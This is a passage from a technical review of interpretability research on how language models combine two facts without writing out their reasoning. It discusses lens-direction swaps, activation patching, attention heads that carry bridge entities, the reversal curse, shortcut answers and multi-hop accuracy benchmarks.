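The Texas experiment covers a single prompt, picked from the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their editing technique also holds features at fixed values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features, so the changes in the model's answers are more informative than those effects. They edited the Texas features as a group, and their method takes the model's attention patterns as given, so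 the experiment shows that Haiku uses Texas but not at which position.

The same limit applies to the larger tests in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which swap J-lens directions at every token position at once. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping the spider direction for the ant direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop prompts, such swaps made the new answer the model's first choice in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

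A successful swap doesn't quite prove that the model did a second lookup. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes the main alternative in his part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. The vector for Paris may be roughly the vector for France plus a direction meaning "capital city". A model could then work out "something French" and "a capital" in parallel and add them, so editing France would change the answer even if the model never retrieved a fact about France. If so, swapping the two answers should work about as well as swapping the two countries at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediates took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers, which Nanda finds persuasive evidence against this alternative. His group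 reproduced the core results in an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, but the two swaps were about equally effective there for some of the prompts he examined.

### Two readable copies in Gemma

Zahedi and colleagues edited one position at a time. They reused the Dallas prompt with Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, and wrote 46 versions about US cities and 51 about cities elsewhere, where the bridge entity is a country. "Dallas" is the description position and "is" is the answer position. The model answered only 25 of the US prompts and 30 of the others correctly. In most of its errors, it gave the bridge entity, such as "Florida" for Tampa or "Switzerland" for Zurich, or repeated the city. The editing tests exclude these failures, so they can't explain why the model makes them. The tests also cover only names that are a single token.

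At the city token, the correct state was among the J-lens's top five words from a median of layer 7, and among the logit lens's top five from layer 22. For countries, the medians were layers 15 and 24. At the answer position in the US prompts, the state appeared in the J-lens at layer 23 and the capital at layer 27, and the state appeared before the capital in 92% of cases. On its own, this sequence suggests that attention copies the state, such as Texas, to the answer position, where the last layers turn it into the capital, Austin.

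To test this, the researchers edited a single vector with a variant of the lens swap. Let $u_w$ be the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to the word $w$. The word's J-lens direction at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat d_w = \frac{J_\ell^{\top} u_w}{\lVert J_\ell^{\top} u_w \rVert},$$

which is the direction of the small change at that layer that, on average, raises the word's score the most. With $o$ for the old word and $n$ for the new one, the edited vector is

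$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat d_o)\,\hat d_o + s\,\lvert h \cdot \hat d_o \rvert\,\hat d_n .$$

The second term removes the vector's component along "Texas", and the third adds $s$ times that amount along "California". The two-hop tests used $s = 4$, so a component of 3 along "Texas" would be replaced by one of 12 along "California". The size of the edit therefore depends on the component the lens measures for the old word, and the swap does nothing where that component is zero.

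On the Dallas question, this edit at "Dallas" in layer 21 was enough to change the model's answer from "Austin", with a probability of 92%, to "Sacramento", with 89%. The table shows how often each kind of swap produced the new capital. For swaps of the state or country at the city token using J-lens directions, it gives the rate at the best layer, which was 21 for the US and 18 for the rest of the world.

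| Swap | US cities | World cities |
|---|---|---|
| State or country, at the city token | 92% | 98% |
| The same, with logit-lens directions | 38% | 25% |
| City for city, at the city token | 65% | 85% |
| State or country, at the answer position | at most 8% | at most 22% |

The figure in the first row is about as high as a single-vector edit can reach, because replacing the whole vector at "Dallas" with the one from the Oakland prompt did no better. Random edits never worked. The samples are small, though. The US figure comes from 40 pairs of cities and has a 95% confidence interval of 82 to 100%.

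The third row helps identify what later layers read at the city token. Replacing Dallas with Oakland can change the answer only if the remaining layers compute the new state, and by the middle of the network the vector already contains Texas, which this swap does not target. An earlier edit would avoid this problem, but in the one-hop tests J-lens swaps succeeded only in the middle layers. Swapping the state changes the result of that computation directly, so its higher success rate suggests that the model mostly reads the state at this token and no longer depends on the city.

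World cities complicate the account because, at the answer position, the J-lens found the capital at the same layer as the country, or earlier, in 77% of these prompts. A memorised direct link from city to capital would produce this pattern, and would also fit the better results for city swaps (85%, against 65% for the US). Swapping the country still redirected nearly every answer, but an edit at four times the original strength may have overridden a shortcut that the model would otherwise have used. The result shows that the model can get the capital from the country, but not how often it does so without intervention.

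### The handoff

To find out at which layers each position matters, Zahedi and colleagues transplanted whole vectors from the Oakland run into the Dallas run, one layer at a time. Replacing the vector at "Dallas" changed the answer only up to layer 24, and replacing the one at "is" changed it only from layer 25 on. By layer 25, therefore, attention has moved the information the model needs to "is", the answer position.

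One-hop questions also have a handoff. When the same model had to name the capital of a country given in the prompt, transplanting Japan's vector into a question about Russia changed the answer from "Moscow" to "Tokyo" up to layer 21, but did not change it from layer 22 onward. *Relation Before Entity* reports the same switch in four other models, on simple prompts about things like a capital or the past tense of a verb. In early layers, transplants changed the answer 90 to 100% of the time at the entity's own token and about 2% of the time at the final token. In late layers, they changed it 2 to 4% of the time at the entity's token and 88 to 97% of the time at the final token.

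| Model | Number of layers | Type of question | Handoff | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | one-hop | 20–22 | 63–69% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | one-hop | 18–20 | 64–71% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | one-hop | 22 | 65% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | two-hop | 25 | 74% |
| Phi-2 | 32 | one-hop | 24–26 | 75–81% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | one-hop | 32 | 89% |

In Gemma, the handoff comes three layers later for two-hop questions than for one-hop questions. The extra hop may well cause this delay, but the one-hop prompts also used a different format, with five worked examples before the question, which could also explain it. After the two-hop handoff, only nine or ten layers remain for any further retrieval at the answer position. In Qwen2.5 3B, only about four layers remain even after a one-hop handoff.

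Not every model keeps the two positions so separate in the early layers. Liu and colleagues ran GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on multi-hop questions that the models answered correctly, and then again with random noise added to the source entity's embedding, the vector with which its token enters the network. They moved single activations from the noisy run into the clean one and measured how much probability the right answer lost:

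$$\text{IE}(i,\ell) = P_{\text{clean}} - P^{(i,\ell)}_{\text{patch}},$$

for position $i$ and layer $\ell$. In Llama 3, damage at the source entity cost far more than damage at the end of the question, in line with the results from Gemma. In GPT-J, early-layer damage at the end of the question cost more, and the effect grew with the number of hops. Liu and colleagues suggest that weaker models rely more on a quick association with the whole question, which they compare to intuition. GPT-J is certainly weak at this task: it failed 56% of the two-hop questions whose separate facts it knew, compared with 41% for Llama 3.

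### The copy at the answer position

On the Dallas question, swapping the state at the answer position made the model answer "California". Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the copy at the city token and does not use the copy at the answer position.

The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is stronger than for the second. In the middle layers, a word's J-lens direction has little to do with the direction that makes the model output the word. The average cosine between them is 0.06 at layer 8 and 0.31 at layer 20, rising to 0.51 by layer 27 and 0.79 by layer 33. A late swap at the answer position therefore partly pushes the model to output "California", and at strength 4 this may mask any effect on the choice of capital. Transplanting the whole vector at that position does work after the handoff, but the vector may contain the state, the capital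 and everything else that attention has moved there, so the result does not show which of them is responsible. The tests establish only that the state, as measured by the J-lens at the answer position, does not behave like an input to the second hop.

They also don't show where the model gets from Texas to Austin. The word order of this prompt would allow the model to complete both hops at "Dallas" and pass the answer to later positions. Or attention could read Texas at "Dallas" and extract its capital while moving the information to a later position, much as Geva and colleagues found for one-hop questions. A swap at "Dallas" would produce "Sacramento" in either case.

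### Attention heads that carry the bridge entity

Each attention layer has many heads that work in parallel and differ in which positions they read and what they write. In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) searched for heads that pass an already identified bridge entity on towards the answer. They tested Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, which have 5,120 heads each, with questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. For each language, they kept questions for which the model could recall both facts and, like Biran and colleagues, removed those it could answer from a shortened prompt.

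To score a head, they multiplied its output by a number $m_h$, normally 1, and calculated how sensitive the model's loss was to that number:

$$I(h) = \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial m_h}\right|_{m_h = 1}.$$

They did this under three conditions, illustrated here with Stephen Harper, a former prime minister of Canada:

- first hop (FH): "What is the country of citizenship of Stephen Harper?"
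- two hops (TH): "What is the capital of the country of citizenship of Stephen Harper?"
- second hop (SH): "What is the capital of Canada?"

The Bridge Routing Score combines the three values after standardising each across all heads:

$$\text{BRS}(h) = z(I_{\text{FH}}) + z(I_{\text{TH}}) - z(I_{\text{SH}}).$$

A head scores highly if it matters when the model has to infer Canada and matters less when the prompt supplies it. But the subtraction would also lower the score of a head that fetched the capital from the token "Canada" in the one-hop question and from "Harper" in the two-hop question, even though that head does the job the score is meant to detect. The weighting also has a considerable effect on which heads are chosen. The two-hop term alone ranks the heads almost identically to the full score (a rank correlation of 0.96), but dropping the first-hop term or doubling the penalty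 retains only about a quarter to a third of the heads originally chosen for all languages.

Those general candidates were the heads with top scores in all five languages, 191 in Llama and 175 in Qwen. Kim and colleagues then replaced each head's output with its average over 450 prompts, which removes information specific to the current question but keeps the output in a normal range. They kept a head only if replacing its output made the right answer less likely, which left 70 heads in Llama and 42 in Qwen. From the remaining heads, they selected further sets for individual languages.

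The main test replaced the outputs of all the general heads together, on two-hop questions that the model had answered correctly. Across the four languages other than English, the negative log-likelihood of the right answer rose by 1.68 to 2.07 in Llama and by 0.84 to 1.15 in Qwen. For Korean in Llama, it rose from 0.72 to 2.79, which means the answer's typical probability fell from 49% to 6%. Replacing random sets of the same number of heads from the same layers raised it by at most 0.053, and the effect of the general heads was 39 to 89 times as large as that of the random sets. The language-specific sets had smaller effects than the general heads, between 0.08 and 0.93.

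Part of this contrast comes from how the heads were selected, because the researchers kept only general heads whose removal did harm and didn't filter the random sets this way. They also ran this final test only on two-hop questions, so some of the heads may help with factual questions in general. There is even less evidence that the heads carry the bridge entity itself. Kim and colleagues looked for it with Patchscopes, but only for the language-specific heads, and they read the whole vector at a head's layer instead of the head's own output. The general heads could be carrying Canada, or they could be carrying Ottawa, which the model had already extracted from its information about Canada. The second possibility would fit the finding in Gemma that editing the state at the answer position rarely changes the capital.

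The chosen heads cluster around layers 14 to 38 of 80 in Llama and 47 to 57 in Qwen. The handoff also came later in Qwen than in Llama, although it was measured in much smaller models.

Strengthening the heads can also correct some errors. Kim and colleagues took questions that a model answered correctly in English but not in another language and doubled the output of the general heads. This corrected 37 to 52% of the failures in Llama, depending on the language, and 12 to 35% in Qwen, compared with averages of about 10% and 5% for random heads. However, on questions that the models had previously answered correctly, accuracy fell to about 90% in Llama and 87% in Qwen. Kim and colleagues describe the original failures as cases where the model gives the heads too little weight. But the size of the heads' output differed by only roughly 1% between failed and successful questions, so a weaker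 signal cannot be the whole explanation, and their output may instead contain the wrong information.

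## What is held about the bridge entity

If the bridge entity is Canada, the vector at the description position might hold only the country's identity, which later layers use to look up a fact. It might already hold facts about Canada, such as its capital, Ottawa. Or it might hold several candidate entities with different strengths, if the model hasn't narrowed them to one. An attention head that moves information away from this position could therefore be carrying Canada or Ottawa, and reading out the name "Canada" doesn't show which.

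If the vector at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" holds facts about both the song and the singer, the risk of confusing them depends on how they are stored. "Superstition" came out in 1972 and Stevie Wonder was born in 1950. Separate directions for "year", "1950" and "1972" would cause confusion, but a single direction for "born in 1950" would not, because songs aren't born. If the vector holds only the two identities, it contains no years to confuse, though the model still has to pick the right identity for its next lookup.

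### Keeping the song and the singer apart

One solution is to give each entity its own set of directions, as in the two-matrix scheme of Wattenberg and Viégas. Bogdan and Lindsey found two codes in Qwen3-32B that roughly resemble this scheme, one for the current character in a list and one for the previous character. The similarities between all pairs of their fifteen traits correlated at only 0.34 across the two codes, whereas they would have been identical if one code were simply a rotated copy of the other.

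The model can nevertheless use its codes for the current and previous characters at once. Bogdan and Lindsey gave it lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." and asked whether any neighbouring characters had opposite traits, though none did. At the word "cool", they removed the direction for "the previous character is tall" and added the one for "the previous character is uncool". This made the model more inclined to report a conflict, but only when they edited the input to the MLPs. The same edit to the information that attention reads from that token had no such effect. The MLPs at "cool" therefore seem to compare the two characters. An MLP at the end of a song title could in principle combine song and singer in the same way, although the model can copy information about Alice from her own tokens, and the singer has none.

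*How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) reports a similar separation in a small transformer trained on chains of facts stated in the prompt. The first layer copies each source entity to the position of the matching bridge entity, storing it in a separate "buffer space". In the second layer, the position of the entity being asked about attends to the bridge entity whose buffer contains a match and copies that bridge entity to itself. The last layer uses this copy to find the answer in the same way.

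That model also separates the two hops by layer. This is another way to avoid confusion, since the song and the singer need not compete if the model has finished using the song before the singer appears. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports the same kind of layer-by-layer lookup in models trained directly on multi-hop questions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes something similar for arithmetic in Claude Opus 4.5, a large general-purpose model. In the J-lens readout at the last token of "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the first intermediate result, 21, reached the top rank about 71% of the way through the network. The second, 42, followed about 8% of the depth later, and the answer, 49, reached the top only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that these were the depths at which each number mattered.

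However, the separation is incomplete. All three numbers began to rise in the ranking together well before 21 reached the top. Similarly, in the Gemma experiments of Zahedi and colleagues, swapping either the city or the state at the city token could redirect the answer in the middle layers, so the later entity had not simply replaced the earlier one.

The relation in the question can also help the model tell the two entities apart, but only when it fits just one of them, as "mother" does and "country of origin" does not. All three solutions are plausible for an unnamed bridge entity, and a model could combine them, but the evidence for each comes mostly from other tasks. The J-lens can't show which solutions a model uses, because it outputs an unordered list of words. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" all appear, the list doesn't show how the model relates them.

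### An identity that several questions can use

It is easier to test whether the vector holds an identity or only the facts already retrieved for one question. If later computations take an identity as input, replacing it should change the answers to many different questions to fit the new identity. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests this with prompts such as "the capital of France is", "most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of". The researchers swapped the J-lens directions for France and China at every token over a band of middle layers, using the same edit for each prompt. The model then gave China's capital, language and continent.

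The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four questions and four items, which gives twelve ordered pairs of items per question and 192 trials in total. The new answer ranked first in 76 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) when the researchers doubled the strength of the edit. Most failures occurred where the original word was only weakly present before the edit, as measured by the cosine similarity between its lens direction and the residual stream. Countries were the most strongly present and swapped most reliably, while number words were the least present and swapped poorly. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the lens directions for words like "four".

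These prompts name France, so they show how a model uses an identity it is given, but not how it represents one it has to infer. Another experiment in the same study is closer to the two-hop case. The model read a short Spanish passage that never named the language, then answered questions that depended on the language. It named García Márquez as a famous author who wrote in it, "Hola" as the word for "hello", and the peseta as the currency before the euro. Swapping the directions for Spanish and French at the question's tokens changed these answers to Victor Hugo, "Bonjour" and the franc. Across eight passages in various languages, the answers changed to match the swap in nearly every trial.

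The edit did not affect other uses of the language. When asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence the researchers had inserted. "Spanish" was about as readable in these tasks as in the others. The model evidently represents the language in more than one form, and it uses the edited form when it has to look up something further.

That form takes up a small part of the vector. For 90 two-hop prompts, the researchers built a fuller representation of each intermediate concept. They averaged the model's activations over prompts that hint at the concept through different clues and ask different things about it, then subtracted the average over all concepts. They split the result into a combination of 25 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part typically accounted for 10 to 15% of the variance. The table shows how often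 swapping each part between two concepts made the new answer the model's top prediction.

| What the researchers swapped | New answer came first |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions of the two names | 60% |
| The part composed of 25 J-lens directions | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-lens part held at its original values | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder acts mostly indirectly, by causing later layers to write the new name into the J-lens directions. The remainder may well contain facts about China, but on its own it rarely determined the answer. The part composed of 25 directions could also include more than the name, since words such as "Chinese" have lens directions too. But it worked no better than swapping the names alone, so any extra words seem to have added little.

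The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. Doing this over the widest range of layers cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-hop questions to almost zero but hardly changed its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Two-hop recall seems to depend on this small part of the vector far more than recognising a correct answer does.

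### A name without its facts

A successful swap doesn't show that the vector already held the relevant fact. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento" after the swap from Texas to California, the later layers may have supplied the capital.

A named entity's identity can be available to a model several layers before a fact about it is. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the input tokens already name her, but the models that Hochman and colleagues studied usually needed several layers to retrieve the fact. This result concerns the tokens of a name, so it does not apply directly to a bridge entity that the prompt never names. Still, it suggests that reading out "Stevie Wonder" at the end of a song title is little evidence that his mother's name is available there.

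Models can also use information without putting it into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a model continuing passages whose lines had roughly equal widths. The model broke its lines at about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the J-lens. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked a two-hop question, the first letter of the number of characters in a line. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties then changed the answer from "F" to "S", but had no effect on where the model broke its lines. A researcher who looks for the name of a bridge entity may therefore miss information that the model holds in another form, though the two-hop swaps suggest that the named form matters most for the second hop.

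### One bridge entity or several

Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, proposed that models represent several possible bridge entities at once, rather than finding or failing to find a single one. In one example, the model must give the first letter of the colour of a common banana. In the middle layers of LLaMA 2 13B, the logit lens gave high scores to colours, such as yellow, brown and green. In the last layers, it gave high scores to letters, and the higher-scoring letters tended to be the initials of the higher-scoring colours.

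If the second hop works on the whole set of candidates in parallel, the scores of the possible answers should follow from the scores of the possible bridge entities. Shalev and colleagues tested the simplest version of this idea,

$$A_2 \approx Q\,A_1,$$

where $A_1$ lists the logit-lens scores of the possible bridge entities in some layer and $A_2$ lists the final scores of the possible answers. The matrix $Q$ depends on the second question but not on the subject. They used 6,547 prompts about the birthplaces of celebrities, with 117 countries as possible bridge entities and 14 types of question, and fitted a separate matrix for each type. On prompts left out of the fit, the country scores explained more than half of the variance in the answer scores on average, from about two thirds of the way through the models. For the first digit of a country's calling code in LLaMA 2 13B, they explained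 86%. In the middle layers, the scores of the countries even predicted the final answers better than the scores of the answers themselves did.

For 100 invented people, the matrices fitted on real celebrities still explained more than 30% of the variance on average. No model can have memorised the calling code of an invented person's birthplace, so a direct link between person and answer can't explain this result. More likely, the models guess a few countries from the sound of the name and answer accordingly.

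Shalev and colleagues related the scores of bridge entities and answers at the end of the prompt, but they acknowledge that they did not test causation. Later work makes this a serious gap. In Gemma, the bridge entity (a state) was also readable at the end of the prompt, but editing it rarely changed the capital the model gave. The country scores in the older models could likewise be a trace of computation done elsewhere.

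A group of related words in a readout can stand for a category, such as "some kind of animal", so a readout full of countries does not have to mean that the model is weighing each one. In the J-lens study, Claude read comma-separated lists of 80 words. After "shark" alone, the readout already included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". In lists from a single category, nearly all 80 words appeared in the readout within the first few items, including words Claude had not yet read. In lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words already read appeared at any comma, and only one or two in any single layer. The matching order that Shalev and colleagues found between countries and answers is harder to explain as the effect of a category, because a category alone would not place France above Belgium.

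A further experiment in the J-lens study suggests that larger models tend to commit to one entity. The researchers replaced the input vector of a country's name with a mixture of two countries,

$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A,$$

in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", and varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. In the early layers, the resulting vector moved gradually from one country to the other. From about 38% of the network's depth onwards, it stayed close to one of them and then switched abruptly at some value of $\alpha$. Even the most evenly balanced mixtures usually ended up near one country or the other. This is ambiguity about which word the model has read, though, and a model that only half remembers who sang a song may behave differently.

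In a newer account of parallel recall, Liu and colleagues suggest that MLPs in the early layers recall a broad range of facts related to the question, including facts from later hops, and that attention in deeper layers extracts the relevant ones. Their evidence is that several entities are often readable at the same token. But these are mostly successive entities in one chain, such as the singer and the singer's mother, rather than rival candidates for the singer. Both this account and the earlier one could be true, but evidence for one does not support the other.

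### The object of one fact and the subject of the next

Even a single, clearly identified bridge entity has two roles. Stevie Wonder is the object of "the singer of 'Superstition' is Stevie Wonder", where the model learns to produce his name, and the subject of "Stevie Wonder's mother is Lula", where it learns to read it. Ordinary training rewards the model for getting each sentence right, which it can do without encoding him the same way in both.

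The reversal curse is the best-known symptom of a mismatch between a model's representations of the same entity. A model that has learned that Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone often can't say who Mary Stone's husband is. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suggest this happens because a transformer forms its representation of an entity in its lower layers when it reads the name, but in its upper layers when it is about to produce the name, and fails to connect the two. People make such connections easily, and think of Paris both when they read about the host of the 2024 Summer Olympics and when they read about the centre of the French Revolution.

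To test the idea, Wang and Sun first trained transformers in which every entity was a single unit with its own learned vector, so there were no names to read or spell out. The training data included many facts in both directions and others in only one direction, and the models were then tested on reversing the one-direction facts. Their mean reciprocal rank was between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 means the right entity always came first. When two-part names replaced the single units, accuracy fell to 0%, regardless of the model's depth.

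They then trained a model to predict the internal vector that its own lower layers produce for the next entity, instead of the words of its name. This forces the two roles to share one encoding, and the model could now reverse many facts it had seen in only one direction. It did worse when it had more layers and when more entities shared parts of their names. Wang and Sun trace this to a second problem, which affects learning. Let $a$ and $b$ be the vectors for two entities, produced by an MLP with hidden activations $\alpha$ and $\beta$. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ and loss $L$ changes the first vector by

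$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\lVert\alpha\rVert^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \;-\; \eta\,\alpha^{\top}\beta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}.$$

The second term moves $a$ according to what the model needs to learn about $b$, and it grows with the overlap between the two sets of activations. The activations for two people with similar names are likely to overlap, so learning about one person disturbs what the model has learned about the other. A special memory layer that keeps such entities apart improved the results considerably once the model had the shared encoding, but it did not help an ordinary transformer.

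Wang and Sun studied reversal, so applying their findings to two-hop questions is an inference. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, tested the two-hop case directly with small models trained on artificial facts. They took the vector a model had formed at the end of the first fact, when it was about to name the bridge entity, and inserted it at the position of the bridge entity's token in the second fact. The model would have given the target entity if the two encodings had been interchangeable, but it failed completely on facts it had only seen separately. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, likewise found that upper layers trained on single facts mostly learn to turn an entity into output rather than look up further facts about it.

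As a remedy, Lin and colleagues added training examples in which the model reads a bridge entity and repeats it. These examples contain no new facts, but they require the model to connect the entity it reads with the entity it writes. Small models of several modern designs then answered almost all unseen two-hop questions when there was only one possible first relation, but accuracy fell steadily as the number of relations rose to nine. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves for a simplified model that two-hop recall requires such examples. Without them, representations that must line up stay nearly at right angles, even after the model has learned every individual fact. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) shows, also in theory, that the same kind of example can overcome the reversal curse, which supports the idea that the two failures are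 related. However, in the simplified model that Lin and colleagues analyse, the repetition examples help because they lead training to associate the source entity directly with the target, so the remedy may not work by repairing the bridge entity's encoding.

Lin and colleagues suggest that models trained on ordinary text gain the missing connection from their frequent practice at repeating what they read. The swaps in Claude provide some independent support. A J-lens direction by construction makes the model more likely to say a word, so it captures an entity as an output. When the direction for French replaced the one for Spanish, the model retrieved French authors, greetings and money, which means the same direction also worked as the subject of further facts. Large models seem to have largely solved the role problem for languages and countries with one-word names, but they may not have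 done so for obscure entities, whose names they have rarely read or written.

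## Answers that do not pass through the bridge entity

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without representing the bridge entity. If its training text often mentioned "Superstition" near the name "Lula", the model may have linked the two directly, so it can answer without identifying Stevie Wonder or recalling who his mother was. Researchers call this a shortcut. Shortcuts make accuracy a poor measure of two-hop recall, and they may explain some of the correct answers for which Patchscopes did not detect the bridge entity.

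### The compositionality gap

The usual measure of how badly a model combines facts is the compositionality gap, which Zhang and colleagues trace to Press and colleagues (2023). Among the two-hop questions for which a model answers both one-hop questions correctly, it is the share that the model still gets wrong:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{both one-hop answers right, two-hop answer wrong}}{\text{both one-hop answers right}}.$$

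Counting only questions whose individual facts the model knows separates failures to combine facts from ignorance of them. Measured this way, Llama 3 8B fails on 41% of MQuAKE's two-hop questions and GPT-J on 56%. For longer questions, the figures from Liu and colleagues imply failure rates of 59% for Llama 3 at both three and four hops, and 73% at three hops and 81% at four for GPT-J.

Shortcuts make the gap look smaller than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model knows both facts behind 100 questions. It answers 30 correctly through the bridge entity and another 20 correctly by association. Its measured gap is 50%, but it would be 70% if only the first 30 answers counted. Liu and colleagues use "shortcut" for a correct multi-hop answer from a model that gets one of the separate facts wrong. That definition covers only the clearest cases, since a model may know both facts and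 still not use them.

### How a model can skip the bridge entity

The most direct shortcut is an association between the source entity and the target entity. In *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Texts about the tower often mention Paris, so a model can answer without retrieving France. They contrast this with a question about the main language of the country where Machu Picchu is. Machu Picchu has a much weaker link to the Spanish language, so the model is more likely to need to retrieve Peru.

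A model can also guess a common answer. In the question "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?", the bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States, which has hosted the Summer Games more often than any other country. A model that always names the United States will be right fairly often on questions of this type, whichever actor they mention. A model could also answer this particular question by associating Johansson with the United States, because she is American and many texts mention both.

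A model can sometimes produce the answer from only part of the prompt. Biran and colleagues removed questions that a model could still complete when the prompt left out the source entity or the first relation, as in "The spouse of Imagine is". Yang, Sun and colleagues similarly reworded each question, hid the source or one of the relations, and checked whether the model still gave the same answer.

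Deletion tests of this kind can err in both directions. A model that completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" may link the song directly to Ono, or it may have used the bridge entity by taking "Imagine" to stand for John Lennon and then looking up his wife. A model may also have memorised an answer that it produces only when given the full wording, and such a question would pass the test.

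Yang, Sun and colleagues count a question as latent reasoning only if it shows no sign of a shortcut, it has a single answer, and the model names the bridge entity when it writes out a chain of thought. Of 4,728 two-hop questions for LLaMA 2 7B, only 328 met these conditions, while 1,878 counted as shortcuts. Across eight models, the shortcut set was between 3.7 and 6.7 times as large as the latent set. Roughly half of the questions fell into neither group, so the ratio is a poor guide to how often models use shortcuts in general.

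### SOCRATES

SOCRATES, a dataset from November 2024, applies stricter controls to facts that models learned in ordinary training. It excludes questions whose source and target might have appeared together in the training text. Companies rarely publish that text, so such a check must search public text collections instead and can miss some documents. The dataset also excludes questions that models can answer by guessing or from part of the prompt.

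Its measure is "latent composability", the share of two-hop questions that a model answers correctly out of those for which it knows both facts. This equals one minus the compositionality gap. For the best models of late 2024, latent composability was about 80% when the bridge entity was a country but only about 5% when it was a year. Overall, chain-of-thought reasoning did much better than latent reasoning.

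The 80% figure is hard to explain by shortcuts, so at least some models of that time could combine two facts without writing out any reasoning. Readouts support this, because the bridge entity was readable more often in the types of question that models answered well. However, SOCRATES has strict exclusions. It drops a question if, for example, a song and the singer's mother appear in the same document, even if the model never relies on that link. Its scores therefore apply to unusual pairings of source and target, and a model may do better or worse on the more familiar questions that people tend to ask.

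### Why countries are easier than years

The number of hops is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the gap between 80% and 5%. The gap must come from what models learn about countries and years, or from how they represent them.

One possible explanation is that models get unequal practice with the two roles of a bridge entity, as the object of one fact and the subject of the next. They get a lot of practice writing years, because many sentences in training text end with the date of a birth or a battle. They probably get less practice starting from a year and retrieving a particular fact about it. Countries, by contrast, often appear in both roles.

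The J-lens swaps in Claude worked best for countries and poorly for number words, which suggests another explanation. If models represent years much as they represent other numbers, a year may not be available in the form the second hop needs.

Questions about countries may also be easier to answer correctly with the wrong bridge entity. A model that wrongly places Machu Picchu in Bolivia will still answer "Spanish", whereas a model that is one year out on Johansson's birth will look for a Summer Olympics in a year that had none. Some correct answers with a country as the bridge could therefore come from a rough idea of the region, and no filter against associations or common answers would remove them. The SOCRATES scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations, and more than one may be true.

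The older LLaMA 2 results already showed this pattern, with questions that identify a country by its national anthem among the most successful types. An average over many question types hides this variation. Adding more questions with countries as bridges would raise a model's score without any change in the model.

### Accuracy in 2026

The SOCRATES figures are two years old, and newer models do much better on questions that are hard to answer with shortcuts. A test from January 2026 includes a question about which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86 and element 86 is radon, but few texts are likely to connect Tesla with radon.

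Most of the questions start with a fact that yields a whole number, such as an age at death, an atomic number or a state's number of seats in the House of Representatives. The number then identifies an element, a US state by its order of admission, or the winner of an award in a given year. Longer questions then ask for a further fact, such as the state's motto or the winner's year of birth. Every template has many possible answers, so a model that always gives the most common one scores below 5%. The same applies to the intermediate values. The questions also avoid phrases such as "17th US president", which a model may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson.

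| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were tested with meaningless filler text after the question, which raised their scores. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. Missing facts explain few failures in models of this generation, since Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the separate one-hop questions, and 96.8% of the multi-hop questions when it could reason in writing. GPT-4 may have known fewer of the facts.

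Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so the test supplied the beginning of the model's reply and counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. The model could in principle still have reasoned without the service reporting it, but this is unlikely to explain much of the Gemini result. Replies were limited to 20 tokens, a much higher limit made little difference, and the model still failed on four-hop questions, which hidden reasoning would have made easy.

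The choice of facts also affects the results, so a ranking of models on one set of facts may not hold on another. On a subset limited to elements and states, which seemed likely to be better known, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%.

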